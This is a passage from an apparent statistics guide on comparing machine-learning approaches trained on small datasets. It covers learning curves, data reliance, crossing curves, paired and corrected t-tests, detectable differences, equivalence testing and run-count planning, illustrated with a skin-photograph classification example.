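| γ fixed | 11.21 | 336.13 | −0.50 | 44.8% | 35.0% | 28.0% |

The two curves stay within 0.3 points of each other at all three sizes, but the predicted error with unlimited data is twice as high in the second fit. A slightly different set of runs could cause a similar shift, so a difference in α between two approaches may mean nothing.

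They therefore summarise the curve near one training size N with two numbers. One is the error e_N, the height of the fitted curve at N. The other is the data reliance β_N, which measures how strongly the error responds to a change in training size:

β_N = −2ηγN^γ

To see where this comes from, plot the error against 1/√n, which makes most learning curves nearly straight. Data reliance is the slope of the curve at N multiplied by 1/√N. Extending the straight line with that slope predicts the error when the amount of data changes by a factor d:

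e(dN) ≈ e_N + (1/√d − 1)β_N

With a quarter of the data, 1/√d is 2 and the error rises by β_N. With four times the data, the error falls by half of β_N, and with unlimited data it falls by β_N. Data reliance therefore has the same units as the error, and adding it to a table takes only one extra column.

Both numbers are fairly stable between fits. In the two fits above, e_400 is 27.9 and 28.0, and β_400 is 18.2 and 16.8. Across all the curves that Hoiem and colleagues fitted both ways, the typical difference was 0.42 points for e_400 and 0.95 for β_400. If the table also lists γ, a reader can reconstruct the whole curve by first computing α = e_N + β_N/(2γ).

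### Two classifiers whose curves cross

Hoiem and colleagues illustrate the method with two classifiers trained on 400 images per class from CIFAR-100. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch has an error of 27.9% and a data reliance of 18.2. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, with only its final layer trained on CIFAR-100, has an error of 32.4% and a data reliance of 5.6.

A standard results table would show A ahead by 4.5 points. With a quarter of the data, the estimated errors are 27.9 + 18.2 = 46.1% for A and 32.4 + 5.6 = 38.0% for B, so B leads by 8.1 points. The curves cross where the two estimates are equal:

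27.9 + 18.2(1/√d − 1) = 32.4 + 5.6(1/√d − 1)

This gives 1/√d − 1 = 4.5/12.6 = 0.357, so d = 0.54. The curves cross at about 54% of the data, near 217 images per class, where both errors are about 34.4%.

The full fitted curves give nearly the same answer. They cross at about 215 images per class and give errors of 44.9% and 37.4% with a quarter of the data. The straight-line estimate becomes less accurate further from N. At 25 images per class it predicts an error of 82.5% for A, against 75.0% on the fitted curve, and below about 16 per class it predicts an error above 100%. It is safest within about a factor of four of N.

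The crossing point is less certain than the two errors. The curves would cross at about 245 images per class if the true gap at 400 per class were 3.5 points instead of 4.5, and at about 194 if it were 5.5 points. A's high data reliance may come partly from tuning. Hoiem and colleagues chose the learning rate on one subset and kept weight decay at 0.0001 for every training size, while Brigato and colleagues found that networks trained from scratch on small datasets needed much stronger weight decay.

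Hoiem and colleagues also found that errors did not follow the curve below 25 images per class (2,500 images in total). A team with 300 photographs should check the fit against its own runs before relying on e_N and β_N.

### When a smooth curve does not fit

The power law assumes that more data always helps (a monotone curve) and that each additional example helps less than the one before (a convex curve). Yan and colleagues built the LCDB 1.1 database to find out how often these assumptions fail. It contains learning curves for 32 learning methods on 265 tabular datasets. The methods range from logistic regression to neural networks such as TabNet, all with fixed settings.

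For each curve, one test compared the two sizes between which the error rose most, to check whether chance could explain the rise. It used 25 repetitions at each size and a stricter significance threshold to allow for the many pairs of sizes. A similar test checked for convexity. On the 72 most carefully selected datasets, without rescaling the features, 9.9% of the curves were not monotone, 11.5% were not convex, and 14.9% failed at least one of the two tests.

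The exact share depends on the test. A slightly less strict correction for multiple comparisons raised it to 19%. However, the test treats the 25 repetitions at each size as independent, even though they come from overlapping splits of one dataset, and this can make a chance rise look real. Standardising the features reduced the share to 11.2%.

The problem is concentrated in a few methods. On all 265 datasets, these shares of the curves failed at least one test:

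| Method | Share of curves that failed |
|---|---|
| CatBoost (decision trees) | 1.5% |
| TabPFN v2 (pretrained network) | 1.5%, on the 210 datasets small enough for it |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 5.3% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% |
| Basic neural network (MLP) | 27.9% |
| TabNet (neural network) | 74.3% |

Yan and colleagues suspect that TabNet's default settings suit large datasets and not small ones. Some peaks in the basic network's curves came from an interaction between batch size and training set size, and standardising the features largely solved that network's problems. Yan and colleagues did not tune hyperparameters, so unsuitable settings may partly explain the irregular curves, and tuning at each training size might remove many of the irregularities.

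The typical squared error of a fitted power law was more than ten times larger on learning curves that were not monotone than on those that were, and the same held for curves that were not convex. Larger violations of monotonicity or convexity also went with larger fitting errors.

Crossing curves also cause problems for teams that use small training sets to eliminate candidates. Successive halving trains every candidate on a little data, drops the worst, and repeats with more data. Yan and colleagues tried it on five methods whose curves rarely cross and five whose curves often do. When curves rarely crossed, it almost always picked the best method or the runner-up. When they often crossed, it did so less often, and the method it picked had a larger error relative to the best. In the skin photograph design, doing badly on 25 photographs is not enough reason to drop an approach if the clinics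 will train on 300.

The team can check its fit by plotting the fitted curve over the measured averages. If the curve misses an average by much more than the noise, the team should connect the averages with straight lines and report them as measured. It can still estimate data reliance, β_N, without a fitted curve by subtracting the measured error at twice N from the error at half of N and dividing by 0.71, because this difference equals 0.71β_N on the straight-line approximation. For classifier A, the fitted errors at 100 and 400 images per class give a β_200 of 24.1, against 24.2 from the formula. With five subsets and a standard error of 0.71 points on each average, the standard error of this estimate is 1.4 points if the averages are independent. Turan proposes a more flexible extrapolation method for curves that are not monotone.

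### When the mean and the median disagree

A learning curve shows the average score of the runs at each training size. This average summarises the runs best when their scores scatter evenly around it. Turan and colleagues tested whether scores do this by training ten kinds of classical classifier, such as logistic regression and random forests, on ten datasets of 150 to 4,970 examples. They trained at every size up to 70% of the dataset, with 1,000 runs per size. A standard test rejected a normal (Gaussian) distribution for about 94% of the sets of scores, and a second test rejected it for 89%.

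The 94% figure overstates the practical problem. With 1,000 scores, the normality test detects even very small departures. Accuracy on a small test set also cannot follow a smooth bell curve because it takes only a limited number of values, such as 46 when there are 45 test examples. The average of many runs can be close to normal even when the individual scores are not.

The effect on rankings is better evidence. Turan and colleagues ranked the classifiers by different statistics and checked whether the top three, or their order, changed:

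| Statistics compared | Chance of a change, accuracy | Chance of a change, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and median | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Mean − 2 standard deviations and 2.5th percentile | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Mean + 2 standard deviations and 97.5th percentile | 0.94 | 0.90 |

A change counts even if two nearly equal classifiers swap places, so 0.42 does not mean that the choice of statistic matters greatly in 42% of cases. The 0.94 may partly result from a bad formula, because the mean plus two standard deviations can exceed 100% accuracy.

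The training size at which one model overtakes another can also depend on the statistic used. On one dataset, Turan and colleagues found that quadratic discriminant analysis overtook logistic regression at about 100 training examples when they compared means, about 200 when they compared 5th percentiles, and about 80 when they compared an upper percentile. A clinic that will train once and wants to avoid a bad result should look at the lower percentile, whose learning curve can differ from the mean's in shape as well as height. On another dataset, the mean for quadratic discriminant analysis rose steadily from the start, but the lower percentile stayed flat until 40 examples.

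The database contains no deep networks, so its percentages may not apply to them. Turan and colleagues say deep learning needs a similar study, and they cite earlier work in which normality was a reasonable assumption for many sources of variation in deep learning. Their results suggest that assuming normality is riskiest with small training sets, because the distributions were usually closer to normal at larger sizes.

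With only 15 runs per size, the median is also less precise than the mean. For normally distributed scores, its standard error is about a quarter larger. A reasonable practice is to rank approaches by the mean, check whether the median gives the same order, and report both if the two orders differ.

### What single numbers hide

A paper that compares many approaches often has room for only one number per approach. Classifiers A and B show how much depends on which number it is. These figures come from their fitted curves:

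| Summary | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error at 400 images per class | 27.9% | 32.4% | A |
| Error at 100 | 44.9% | 37.4% | B |
| Average error at 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 | 48.2% | 38.2% | B |
| Average error at 100, 200, 300 and 400 | 34.7% | 34.4% | B, narrowly |
| Average error at 200, 300 and 400 | 31.3% | 33.4% | A |
| Images per class needed for 40% error | 139 | 60 | B |
| Images per class needed for 30% error | 321 | More than 400 | A |

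The averages are versions of the area under the learning curve. Viering and Loog note that this measure treats all training sizes as equally likely and cannot distinguish approaches whose curves cross. It also depends on which sizes the researchers ran, as the three averages show. If the team knows how many clinics will train at each size, it can weight the sizes accordingly, so that the average estimates mean performance across those clinics.

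The amount of data needed to reach a target is easier to interpret, especially when labels are expensive. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) recommend this measure for comparing pretrained features in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*. They define the sample complexity for a target loss ε as the smallest n at which the expected loss is at most ε. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits from raw pixels, features from a network pretrained on CIFAR-10, and features from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images.

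| Measure | CIFAR-10 features | Raw pixels | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with 60 examples | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| Loss with 31,936 examples | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Examples needed for a loss of 0.1 | 3,395 | 31,936 | More than 31,936 |

The autoencoder features were the best of the three with 60 examples and the worst with 31,936. With only 60 examples, the target measure would have been "more than 60" for all three, so it would not have ranked them. This is an advantage over the loss at a single size, which always ranks one approach first, even when none is good enough to use.

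The result still depends on the target error. B needs 0.43 times as much data as A to reach 40% error, 0.88 times as much to reach 35%, and about 3.5 times as much to reach 30% if its fitted curve holds beyond 400 images per class. A single multiplier summarises the comparison well only when it is roughly the same at every target error. For example, Hoiem and colleagues found that data augmentation on a scene recognition task had the same effect as about 1.8 times as much data at every training size.

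*SpiderNets* reports how many images each network needs to reach 50% and 95% of its total improvement. Transformers needed 45 to 59 images for 50% and 194 to 255 for 95%, while convolutional networks needed 91 to 102 and 392 to 439. This measure can hide poor performance because it is relative to each network's own improvement. A network that quickly settles at a high error would look as efficient as one that quickly settles at a low error.

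The 95% point also adds no information to the 50% point. *SpiderNets* fits an exponential curve, y = a·exp(−bx) + c, which puts the 50% point at ln 2/b and the 95% point at ln 20/b, always 4.32 times as far along. The amount of data needed depends heavily on the choice of curve. Suppose a model has been trained on 50 images, and we want to remove 95% of the error that more data could still remove. On an exponential with a 95% point of 194 images, this takes 194 additional images. On a power law with γ = −0.5, it takes 400 times as much data, or 20,000 images in total. The experiment had only 313 images, so the 95% points for the convolutional networks lie beyond the data. The claim that the transformers had nearly reached their limit also depends on the exponential form.

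Two other measures reduce the whole curve to one number. Whitney and colleagues define the surplus description length as the sum of L(n) − ε over every size n at which the expected loss L(n) is above the target ε. Unlike the sample complexity, it counts improvement before the loss reaches the target, but a long, slow approach to the target can dominate the total. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) objects to a version that measures the surplus above the best possible loss, because that loss may be unknown and the calculation needs effectively unlimited data. It instead uses the test loss that the trained model reached, so the measure can be computed on any dataset. However, a model that learned nothing would have the same loss throughout and a surplus of zero, so the measure cannot rank approaches unless the report also gives their final loss.

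The exponent γ is also a poor summary, because it only describes how fast the removable error shrinks, with more negative values meaning faster. Hoiem and colleagues trained only the final layer of a network whose other weights were random, and found γ = −0.84, compared with −0.41 for A. The network's error at 400 images per class was still 79%, because almost none of it was removable.

The most useful single number for the clinics is the average score at 300 photographs, because they will train on that many. The next column should give data reliance at 300, to show how the choice might change for a clinic with 150 or 600 photographs. If the curves cross within that range, the table should also give the crossing point and the scores on both sides of it. Eve and colleagues rank the approaches separately at every training size, which avoids combining sizes at which different approaches perform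 best.

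## Deciding whether one approach is better than another

Once the team has plotted its learning curves, one approach usually lies above the other at the training-set size that matters. Three questions about that gap are easy to confuse: whether A is better than B on average, whether a single new run of each would show it, and whether the gap is large enough to matter. In the earlier example, A's expected accuracy was 81% and B's was 80%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. A is better on average, but one run of each puts A ahead only 68% of the time. More runs would make the team surer of the averages but would not change the 68%. Whether one point matters depends on how harmful a missed melanoma is and how much longer A takes to train.

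### Comparing the approaches subset by subset

In a paired comparison, the team trains both approaches on the same subsets, tests them on the same photographs and analyses the differences. Here are A's subset averages from the earlier grid, with invented averages for B:

| Subset | A | B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 68.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 72.0 | 71.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 2.0 |
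| 4 | 71.0 | 70.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 2.0 |
| Average | 72.0 | 70.6 | 1.4 |

Subset 1 is hard for both approaches, and the subtraction removes that shared difficulty. The paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error:

t = d̄ / (s_d / √K)

Here d̄ is 1.4, and s_d, the standard deviation of the five differences, is 0.65. The standard error is 0.29, t is 4.8, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.6 to 2.2 points. If the team ignored the pairing, the standard error would be 0.94 and the interval would run from −0.8 to 3.6 points, which includes zero.

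Bouthillier and colleagues recommend pairing every source of randomness that both approaches share, including the data split and the order of the examples. Pairing the initial weights of two different architectures helps little but does no harm.

The test has five data points, one per subset, however many seeds the team ran. Krishnamachari describes the mistake of counting dependent observations as independent, which statisticians call pseudoreplication. Suppose two approaches are equally good on average, but the gap between them has a variance of 2.0 between subsets and another 2.0 between seeds. If the team treats the 20 differences (5 subsets × 4 seeds) as independent, they will wrongly conclude that one approach is better more than a fifth of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

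*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) avoids treating clustered runs as independent. It uses a public collection of 25 independently pretrained BERT models, each fine-tuned with five seeds, but takes only one fine-tuning seed per model. This gives 25 independent runs instead of 125 clustered ones.

### Resampling whole subsets

To bootstrap a paired comparison, the team resamples the five subsets with replacement, as in the previous section, keeping all the runs of both approaches on a subset together, and averages the differences in each resample. The middle 95% of these averages spans 0.9 to 1.9 points, about 60% of the width of the t-test's interval. Five subsets are again too few for the bootstrap, so the t-test is safer. With 15 or 20 subsets, the bootstrap becomes useful for quantities whose confidence intervals have no simple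 formula, such as a difference in medians or the training-set size at which two learning curves cross.

Resampling subsets with their runs kept together accounts for variation between seeds only if each subset has its own seeds. If the subsets share seeds, the team must resample the seeds too. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026) compares models on data from participants and households, using the same five seeds throughout. In one comparison, the gain was 0.0037. Averaging over the seeds first and resampling only the households gave an interval of 0.0004 to 0.0075, which excludes zero. Resampling the seeds as well gave −0.0031 to 0.0128, which includes zero, and the paper reports no effect.

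The 500 test photographs also add uncertainty. Every run shares them, so resampling the subsets cannot show whether they happened to favour A. The team can calculate, for each photograph, the share of A's runs that got it right minus the share of B's. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 0.2. Dividing by √500 gives a standard error of 0.9 points, about three times the 0.29 from the subsets. Combining the two gives a standard error of about 0.94, and the interval widens to roughly −0.5 to 3.3. The evidence would then show that A is better on these 500 photographs, but not that it is better for new patients.

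Running more seeds does little to reduce the uncertainty that comes from a limited set of test maps. *Memory or a Clock?* needed 21 seeds to estimate the gap between two agents to within 5 points on its 64 test maps, and 178 to estimate it that precisely for new maps. For one of the agents on its own, no number of seeds would have given that precision for new maps, and the paper recommends using more test maps.

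### The corrected resampled t-test

Many studies draw a new test set with each training set, for example by splitting the data 80:20 at random ten times. The splits reuse the same examples, so their results are correlated, and the ordinary paired t-test makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Suppose each of J splits gives a difference with variance v, and any two differences have correlation ρ. By the earlier formula for correlated runs, the average of the J differences has variance v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/J), while the sample variance S² estimates only v(1 − ρ). Dividing one by the other gives

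variance of the average = S² × (1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ))

The ordinary t-test leaves out the second term. Nobody can measure ρ reliably from one dataset, so Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, use an approximation. They assume that the loss on a test example depends on the example and on the size of the training set, but not on which examples were in it. Then ρ equals the test share of the data, and the test becomes

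t = d̄ / √((1/J + n_test/n_train) × S²)

with J − 1 degrees of freedom. For ten 80:20 splits, the ratio n_test/n_train is 0.25. The standard error is √0.35 = 0.59 times S instead of √0.10 = 0.32 times S, so it is 1.87 times as wide. With 100 splits it would be 5.1 times as wide as the ordinary one. More splits shrink only the 1/J term, so the standard error never falls below half of S. In their simulations, Nadeau and Bengio gained little power from more than 15 splits.

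Those simulations drew 500 datasets of 300 examples from 20,000 distorted printed letters and compared a decision tree with a nearest-neighbour classifier. Each test was meant to give false alarms 10% of the time. The ordinary test on resampled data gave far more. The corrected test's rate was about 10% or slightly lower when the training sets were nine times as large as the test sets.

The correction can change whether a difference is statistically significant. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 50 splits at 90:10, an average difference of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.040. The ordinary test gives t = 4.42 and p = 0.000055, while the corrected test gives t = 1.73 and p = 0.091.

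The correction is approximate and can be too strict or too lenient. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) examines tests of whether a treatment works better for some people than others, where theory gives the true correlation between folds. With many covariates and three or more folds, the correction overstates the variance, and the plain paired t-test understates it. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026) cites a proof by Bengio and Grandvalet that no estimator of the variance of k-fold cross-validation is unbiased for all data. It reports uncorrected p-values from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵⁶ but rejects them as unreliable and relies on the corrected ones.

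The formula needs a different ρ for the skin photograph design, because the test set there is fixed and only the training subsets overlap. At 300 photographs, two subsets share 66 on average, so ρ is at most about 0.22. With ρ = 0.22, the multiplier is 1/5 + 0.22/0.78 = 0.48 instead of 0.20, which raises the standard error from 0.29 to 0.45 and widens the interval to 0.1 to 2.7 points. This is the worst case, because the runs do not share the variation due to seeds. *Beyond Differences* (2026) estimates ρ from the overlap of both the training sets and the test sets, weighting each by its share of the variance.

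### How often A beats B in one run

Bouthillier and colleagues prefer a criterion based on single runs. They define P(A > B) as the probability that A scores higher than B across data splits, initial weights and other sources of randomness, and estimate it as the share of paired runs that A wins. Their rule has four steps:

1. Train A and B in at least 29 pairs, with a new data split and new seeds for each pair.
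2. Calculate the share of pairs that A wins.
3. Bootstrap the pairs to get a 95% confidence interval for this share.
4. Conclude that A is better if the lower end is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75.

The 0.75 threshold separated noise from typical published improvements on the five tasks studied. If both approaches have normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ and the pairing has no effect, then P(A > B) = Φ(Δ/(σ√2)), where Δ is the gap between their mean scores, and a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of 0.95σ. In the worked example this is 1.4 points, so A's true lead of one point is below the threshold.

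The 29 comes from a formula by Noether for the Mann-Whitney test, which compares two sets of scores by their ranks:

N ≥ ((z_α + z_β) / (√6 × (γ − 0.5)))²

Here γ is the threshold, and z_α and z_β are both 1.645, for a 5% rate of false alarms and a 5% rate of missed differences. With γ = 0.75 the formula gives 28.9, which rounds up to 29 runs. With γ = 0.6 it gives 181 runs, so the rule is impractical for small improvements.

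In simulations by Bouthillier and colleagues, comparing one run of each approach gave false alarms about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of meaningful differences. Requiring the averages to differ by about as much as a typical published improvement gave fewer than 5% false alarms but missed about 90%. Their proposed rule gave about 5% false alarms and missed about 30%, even with only one hyperparameter search per approach. These results are good evidence against relying on single runs. They are weak evidence against comparing averages, because the averages had to differ by twice the standard deviation of a single run, however many runs there were. Bouthillier and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold was the main problem. A t-test adjusts its threshold to the variance and the number of runs.

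The rule also has two weak points. An interval from 0.55 to 0.80 passes, although the best estimate is probably below 0.75. And if A wins every pair, the bootstrap interval runs from 1 to 1, even with only five pairs, where two equally good approaches would produce that result for A 3% of the time. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend this bootstrap only when P(A > B) is below 0.95.

### Rankings that reverse as the training set grows

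Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, apply these questions to small training sets. They compare six methods that predict a distribution. Four also appear in their study of variance peaks: a single network with a variance output, a deep ensemble, MC dropout and Bayes by Backprop. The fifth, SWAG, fits a normal distribution to the weights a network passes through late in training. The sixth, conformal prediction, sets the width of its intervals from the errors on held-out examples.

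Four of the five regression datasets are real and cover building energy use, concrete strength, the Kin8nm robot arm and the drag on yachts. The fifth is synthetic. Zhan and colleagues trained on 30, 50, 100, 200 and 500 examples where the dataset was large enough. At each size they drew 50 random subsets and scored every network on a fixed test set.

They modelled the CRPS of method m on subset i as

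y_mi = μ_m + γ_i + noise with variance σ_m²

Here μ_m is the method's average score, γ_i is the difficulty that subset i poses for every method, and each method has its own variance. Bayesian fitting produces thousands of plausible values for the averages. The probability that one method is better is the share of these in which its average CRPS is lower, and Zhan and colleagues count a probability above 0.95 as strong support. These are the probabilities that dropout beats a deep ensemble:

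| Training size | Kin8nm | Synthetic | Energy | Concrete | Yacht |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.45 | – |
| 500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.95 | – |

On the synthetic data, the probability rises from 0.014 at 30 examples to 1.000 at 50. On the energy data, it falls from 1.000 at 50 examples to 0.019 at 200. On concrete, it stays below 0.95, with a final value of 0.945 before rounding. Other pairs also rank differently across datasets. For example, Bayes by Backprop beats dropout on concrete from 100 examples upward but loses to it on the synthetic data.

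The average scores in Zhan and colleagues' table show the reversal on the synthetic data, although they conclude that it is invisible there. The ensemble leads at 30 examples, with an average CRPS of 0.223 against 0.240 for dropout, and dropout leads at 50, with 0.192 against 0.206. The averages don't show how reliable a lead is. At 50 examples, dropout leads by 0.019 on concrete and by 0.014 on the synthetic data, but the probability that it is really better on concrete is only 0.84 because scores there vary much more.

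A simple calculation gives nearly the same probabilities as the hierarchical model. On concrete at 50 examples, the standard deviations are 0.073 and 0.112, so the standard error of the gap over 50 subsets is √((0.073² + 0.112²)/50) = 0.019. The gap is one standard error, which gives a probability of 0.84 under a normal distribution. The hierarchical model is more useful when there are few subsets, because it stabilises the estimates of each method's variance.

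Two choices by Zhan and colleagues limit what the reversals show. They used the same training settings at every training-set size, so some methods may have lost their lead because those settings no longer suited them. They also excluded SWAG runs that failed to converge, which made up 42% of the runs with 30 synthetic examples. A team that would face such failures in practice should include them in its comparison.

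### Whether a new run would show the gap

The minimum detectable difference (MDD) answers the question about a new run. In the definition that Zhan and colleagues use, it is the smallest true gap for which one new run of each method would come out in the right order 80% of the time:

MDD = 0.84 × √(σ_A² + σ_B² + variance of the estimated gap)

The value that 80% of a standard normal distribution lies below is 0.84. (The paper's appendix lists 1.28, which is the value for 90%, but its main results fit 0.84.) With 50 subsets the last term is negligible. For dropout and the ensemble on the synthetic data at 50 examples, the standard deviations are 0.015 and 0.017:

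0.84 × √(0.015² + 0.017²) = 0.019

The gap of 0.014 is smaller than this. Dropout is almost certainly better on average, because the gap is more than four standard errors over 50 subsets, but one new run of each would show it only 73% of the time. The same calculation at every size gives:

| Training size | Better on average | Gap in CRPS | MDD | Chance that one new run of each shows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
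| 30 | Ensemble | 0.017 | 0.043 | 63% |
| 50 | Dropout | 0.014 | 0.019 | 73% |
| 100 | Dropout | 0.016 | 0.015 | 82% |
| 200 | Dropout | 0.025 | 0.009 | 99% |
| 500 | Dropout | 0.021 | 0.005 | Over 99% |

At 50 examples, Zhan and colleagues report an MDD of 0.021, a gap of 0.015 and a 72% chance. They conclude that reaching 80% takes at least 200 examples. The simple calculation puts the change near 100 examples, where the gap and the MDD are too close to separate. The 500-example subsets come from a pool of 840 and overlap heavily, so the true MDD at that size could be up to 1.6 times larger, but it would still be less than half the gap.

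This is a low standard of detection, since the new runs only have to come out in the right order. Averaging R runs of each method divides the MDD by √R, so at 50 examples two runs of each lower it to 0.013, just below the gap.

### Whether the gap is large enough to matter

With enough runs, any true difference becomes statistically significant, so the team should decide the smallest gap worth acting on before it sees the results. Suppose the clinics would switch approaches only for a gain of at least one point of accuracy. The interval of 0.6 to 2.2 points shows that A is better on the test photographs, but not that it is better by at least one point.

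Equivalence testing uses the same margin to check whether two approaches perform about equally well. If the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely between −1 and +1 point, the team can conclude that there is no difference of practical size, with a 5% risk of being wrong. An interval that includes zero is not enough, because it may also include a gap of three points.

The 0.75 threshold of Bouthillier and colleagues is also a margin, but its size depends on the noise. It corresponds to a gap of 1.4 points when the standard deviation is 1.5 points, and only 0.5 points when the standard deviation is 0.5. A clinic should set its margin in points of accuracy or missed melanomas, because these mean the same thing in every experiment.

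### Testing at several training sizes

A team that tests for a difference at each of six training sizes, using the 5% level, has up to a 26% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent. The simplest remedy is to choose one size in advance, here 300, base the main conclusion on it and report the other results as exploratory.

If the claim covers all the training sizes, the team has to adjust for the number of tests. With six tests, Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) applies the method to 20 corrected t-tests. It also warns that the t-test correction accounts for overlapping splits but does not make one fixed dataset a sample of organisations.

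Holm's method works for any set of tests, but it is stricter than necessary when neighbouring tests are closely related, as they are when the subset of 200 photographs contains the subset of 100. Resampling whole learning curves takes this relationship into account. Feng, Han and colleagues (2026) did this in *SPARC*, a framework for choosing materials experiments, to test whether more data would improve a fixed model. They made 20 random 80:20 splits, trained models on nested subsets within each split, and tested those models on that split's test set. They then resampled complete curves 2,000 times. A curve from an unlucky split therefore stays low at every size, whereas resampling each size separately would mix points from different splits and hide this dependence.

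The resulting intervals can be wide. For a dataset of 99 polymers, the fitted curve reached half of its improvement at 32 training examples, with a 90% interval from 25 to 104, so the upper end exceeds the size of the dataset. Feng and colleagues note that the intervals measure variation across repeated splits of the same data, not across independent datasets.

The same resampling can test a claim that two learning curves cross. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) does this for curves that show how often a language model solves a problem within k attempts, and the method carries over to training sizes:

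1. Calculate the average gap and its standard error at every training size.
2. Resample whole curves of differences. In each resample, divide the deviation of the gap from its original value by the standard error at that size, and record the largest result across sizes, ignoring the sign.
3. Take the value c that 95% of these maxima fall below, and draw a band of ±c standard errors around the gap at every size.

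The curves cross if the band lies entirely above zero at one size and entirely below it at another. This is a stricter standard than two separate tests. The tumour classifiers that Eve and colleagues compared meet at least the weaker standard, since they differ significantly in opposite directions at 24 and 240 images. The skin photograph design has only five series of subsets, which is too few to estimate c well, so Holm's method with paired t-tests is the better choice there.

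### Scores that are not normally distributed

The t-tests assume that the average difference is roughly normally distributed. Turan and colleagues found that individual scores often are not, especially with small training sets. But Bouthillier and colleagues found that scores were close to normal on all their tasks but one, where the small test set limited the number of values a score could take.

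A sign-flip test does not require the differences between A and B to be normally distributed. If A and B are equally good, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The team calculates the total for every combination of signs and finds the share of totals at least as far from zero as the observed one. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses this test and notes that the differences must be symmetric about zero if the approaches are equal, and that equal averages are not enough. If A fails badly on one run in ten and B never does, the result can reflect the lopsided shape of the differences instead of the averages.

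With five subsets there are only 32 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625, and the test can't reach the 5% level even though A won on all five subsets in the example. With six subsets, the minimum is 0.031. With three seeds, the minimum for the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a similar test based on ranks, is 0.25, as *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) points out. The t-test reaches p = 0.009 on the five differences only because it assumes a normal distribution.

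For skewed scores, *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) describes the BCa bootstrap, which adjusts the ends of the interval for bias and skewness. The BCa bootstrap cannot make up for having few subsets. The corrected t-test does not help with skewness, because it changes only the standard error. If a few failed runs cause the skew, the team should report the failure rate separately and also compare the medians.

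### Planning the number of runs

A small experiment may find no difference simply because it has too few runs. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) compared a new method with four baselines using five seeds each and could not show a difference in one environment. Simulations based on those runs showed that if the baselines' error were 1.5 times as large as the new method's, the test would detect the difference 33% of the time with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with 15. With 15 seeds, the difference from every baseline was significant (p < 0.002).

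For a paired comparison, the number of subsets needed to detect a true gap Δ 80% of the time at the 5% level is approximately

K = 7.85 × (σ_d/Δ)² + 2

where σ_d is the standard deviation of the differences between subset averages:

| True gap | Subsets needed |
|---|---|
| 1.5 σ_d | 6 |
| σ_d | 10 |
| 0.5 σ_d | 34 |
| 0.25 σ_d | 128 |

With σ_d = 0.65, as in the example, detecting a gap of half a point takes about 16 subsets. But an estimate of σ_d from five subsets is very rough, and the true value could be nearly three times as large, which would require about eight times as many subsets. A pilot with ten subsets gives a better estimate, and it is safer to plan for a σ_d somewhat above it. When the pool is small, overlap between subsets limits the benefit of adding more, and only more labelled examples can remove that limit.

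The number of runs needed also depends on the choice of score. *Memory or a Clock?* calculates that detecting a 10-point gap in the share of runs that learn the task takes 93 seeds, and a 5-point gap takes 369. Reducing each run to a yes-or-no result discards most of its information, so a comparison with few runs should use a continuous score.

The team should fix the number of runs in advance. If it keeps adding runs and retesting until the p-value drops below 0.05, a false positive becomes more likely.

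### Using training logs to sharpen a comparison

Training logs offer a possible way to narrow the interval without more runs. Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, tested the idea on 450 image classifiers: three architectures on three datasets, with 50 runs of each combination. If runs with a low validation loss early in training tend to finish with high accuracy, part of the variation in the final scores is predictable, and the analyst can remove it:

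adjusted score = score − θ × (early loss − average early loss)

θ is the slope that relates early loss to final accuracy. If the correlation between the two is r, the adjustment removes up to r² of the variance. Huang estimates θ separately for each approach, because a shared slope could remove part of the real difference between them. The slope for each run comes from other runs, so that it cannot fit that run's noise. The reported gap stays the same, and only its interval changes.

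Before looking at the results, Huang chose to adjust for the validation loss a third of the way through training. With 50 runs of each approach, the adjustment narrowed the interval in eight of the nine comparisons, by 1.9% to 8.8%. The largest reduction was about what ten extra runs would have achieved. With ten runs of each approach, the interval widened in all nine comparisons, because estimating the slope added more noise than the adjustment removed.

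We searched the logs for the statistic that best predicted accuracy, with 672 to 1,719 candidates per combination. Using that statistic increased the variance in six of the nine combinations, by up to 41%. With about 40 runs to learn from and so many candidates, the search mostly finds chance correlations.

The adjustment did not change any conclusion in the study, because the smallest gap between architectures was a full point and the widest interval was only ±0.23. Huang also did not test it on scarce data. The smallest training set had 45,000 images, and the early loss was measured on 5,000 validation images. With 40 validation photographs, the early loss would be much noisier. Huang advises against the adjustment if the team also uses the early loss to choose when to stop training. A team with five or ten subsets should skip the adjustment.

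### Verdicts and the wording they permit

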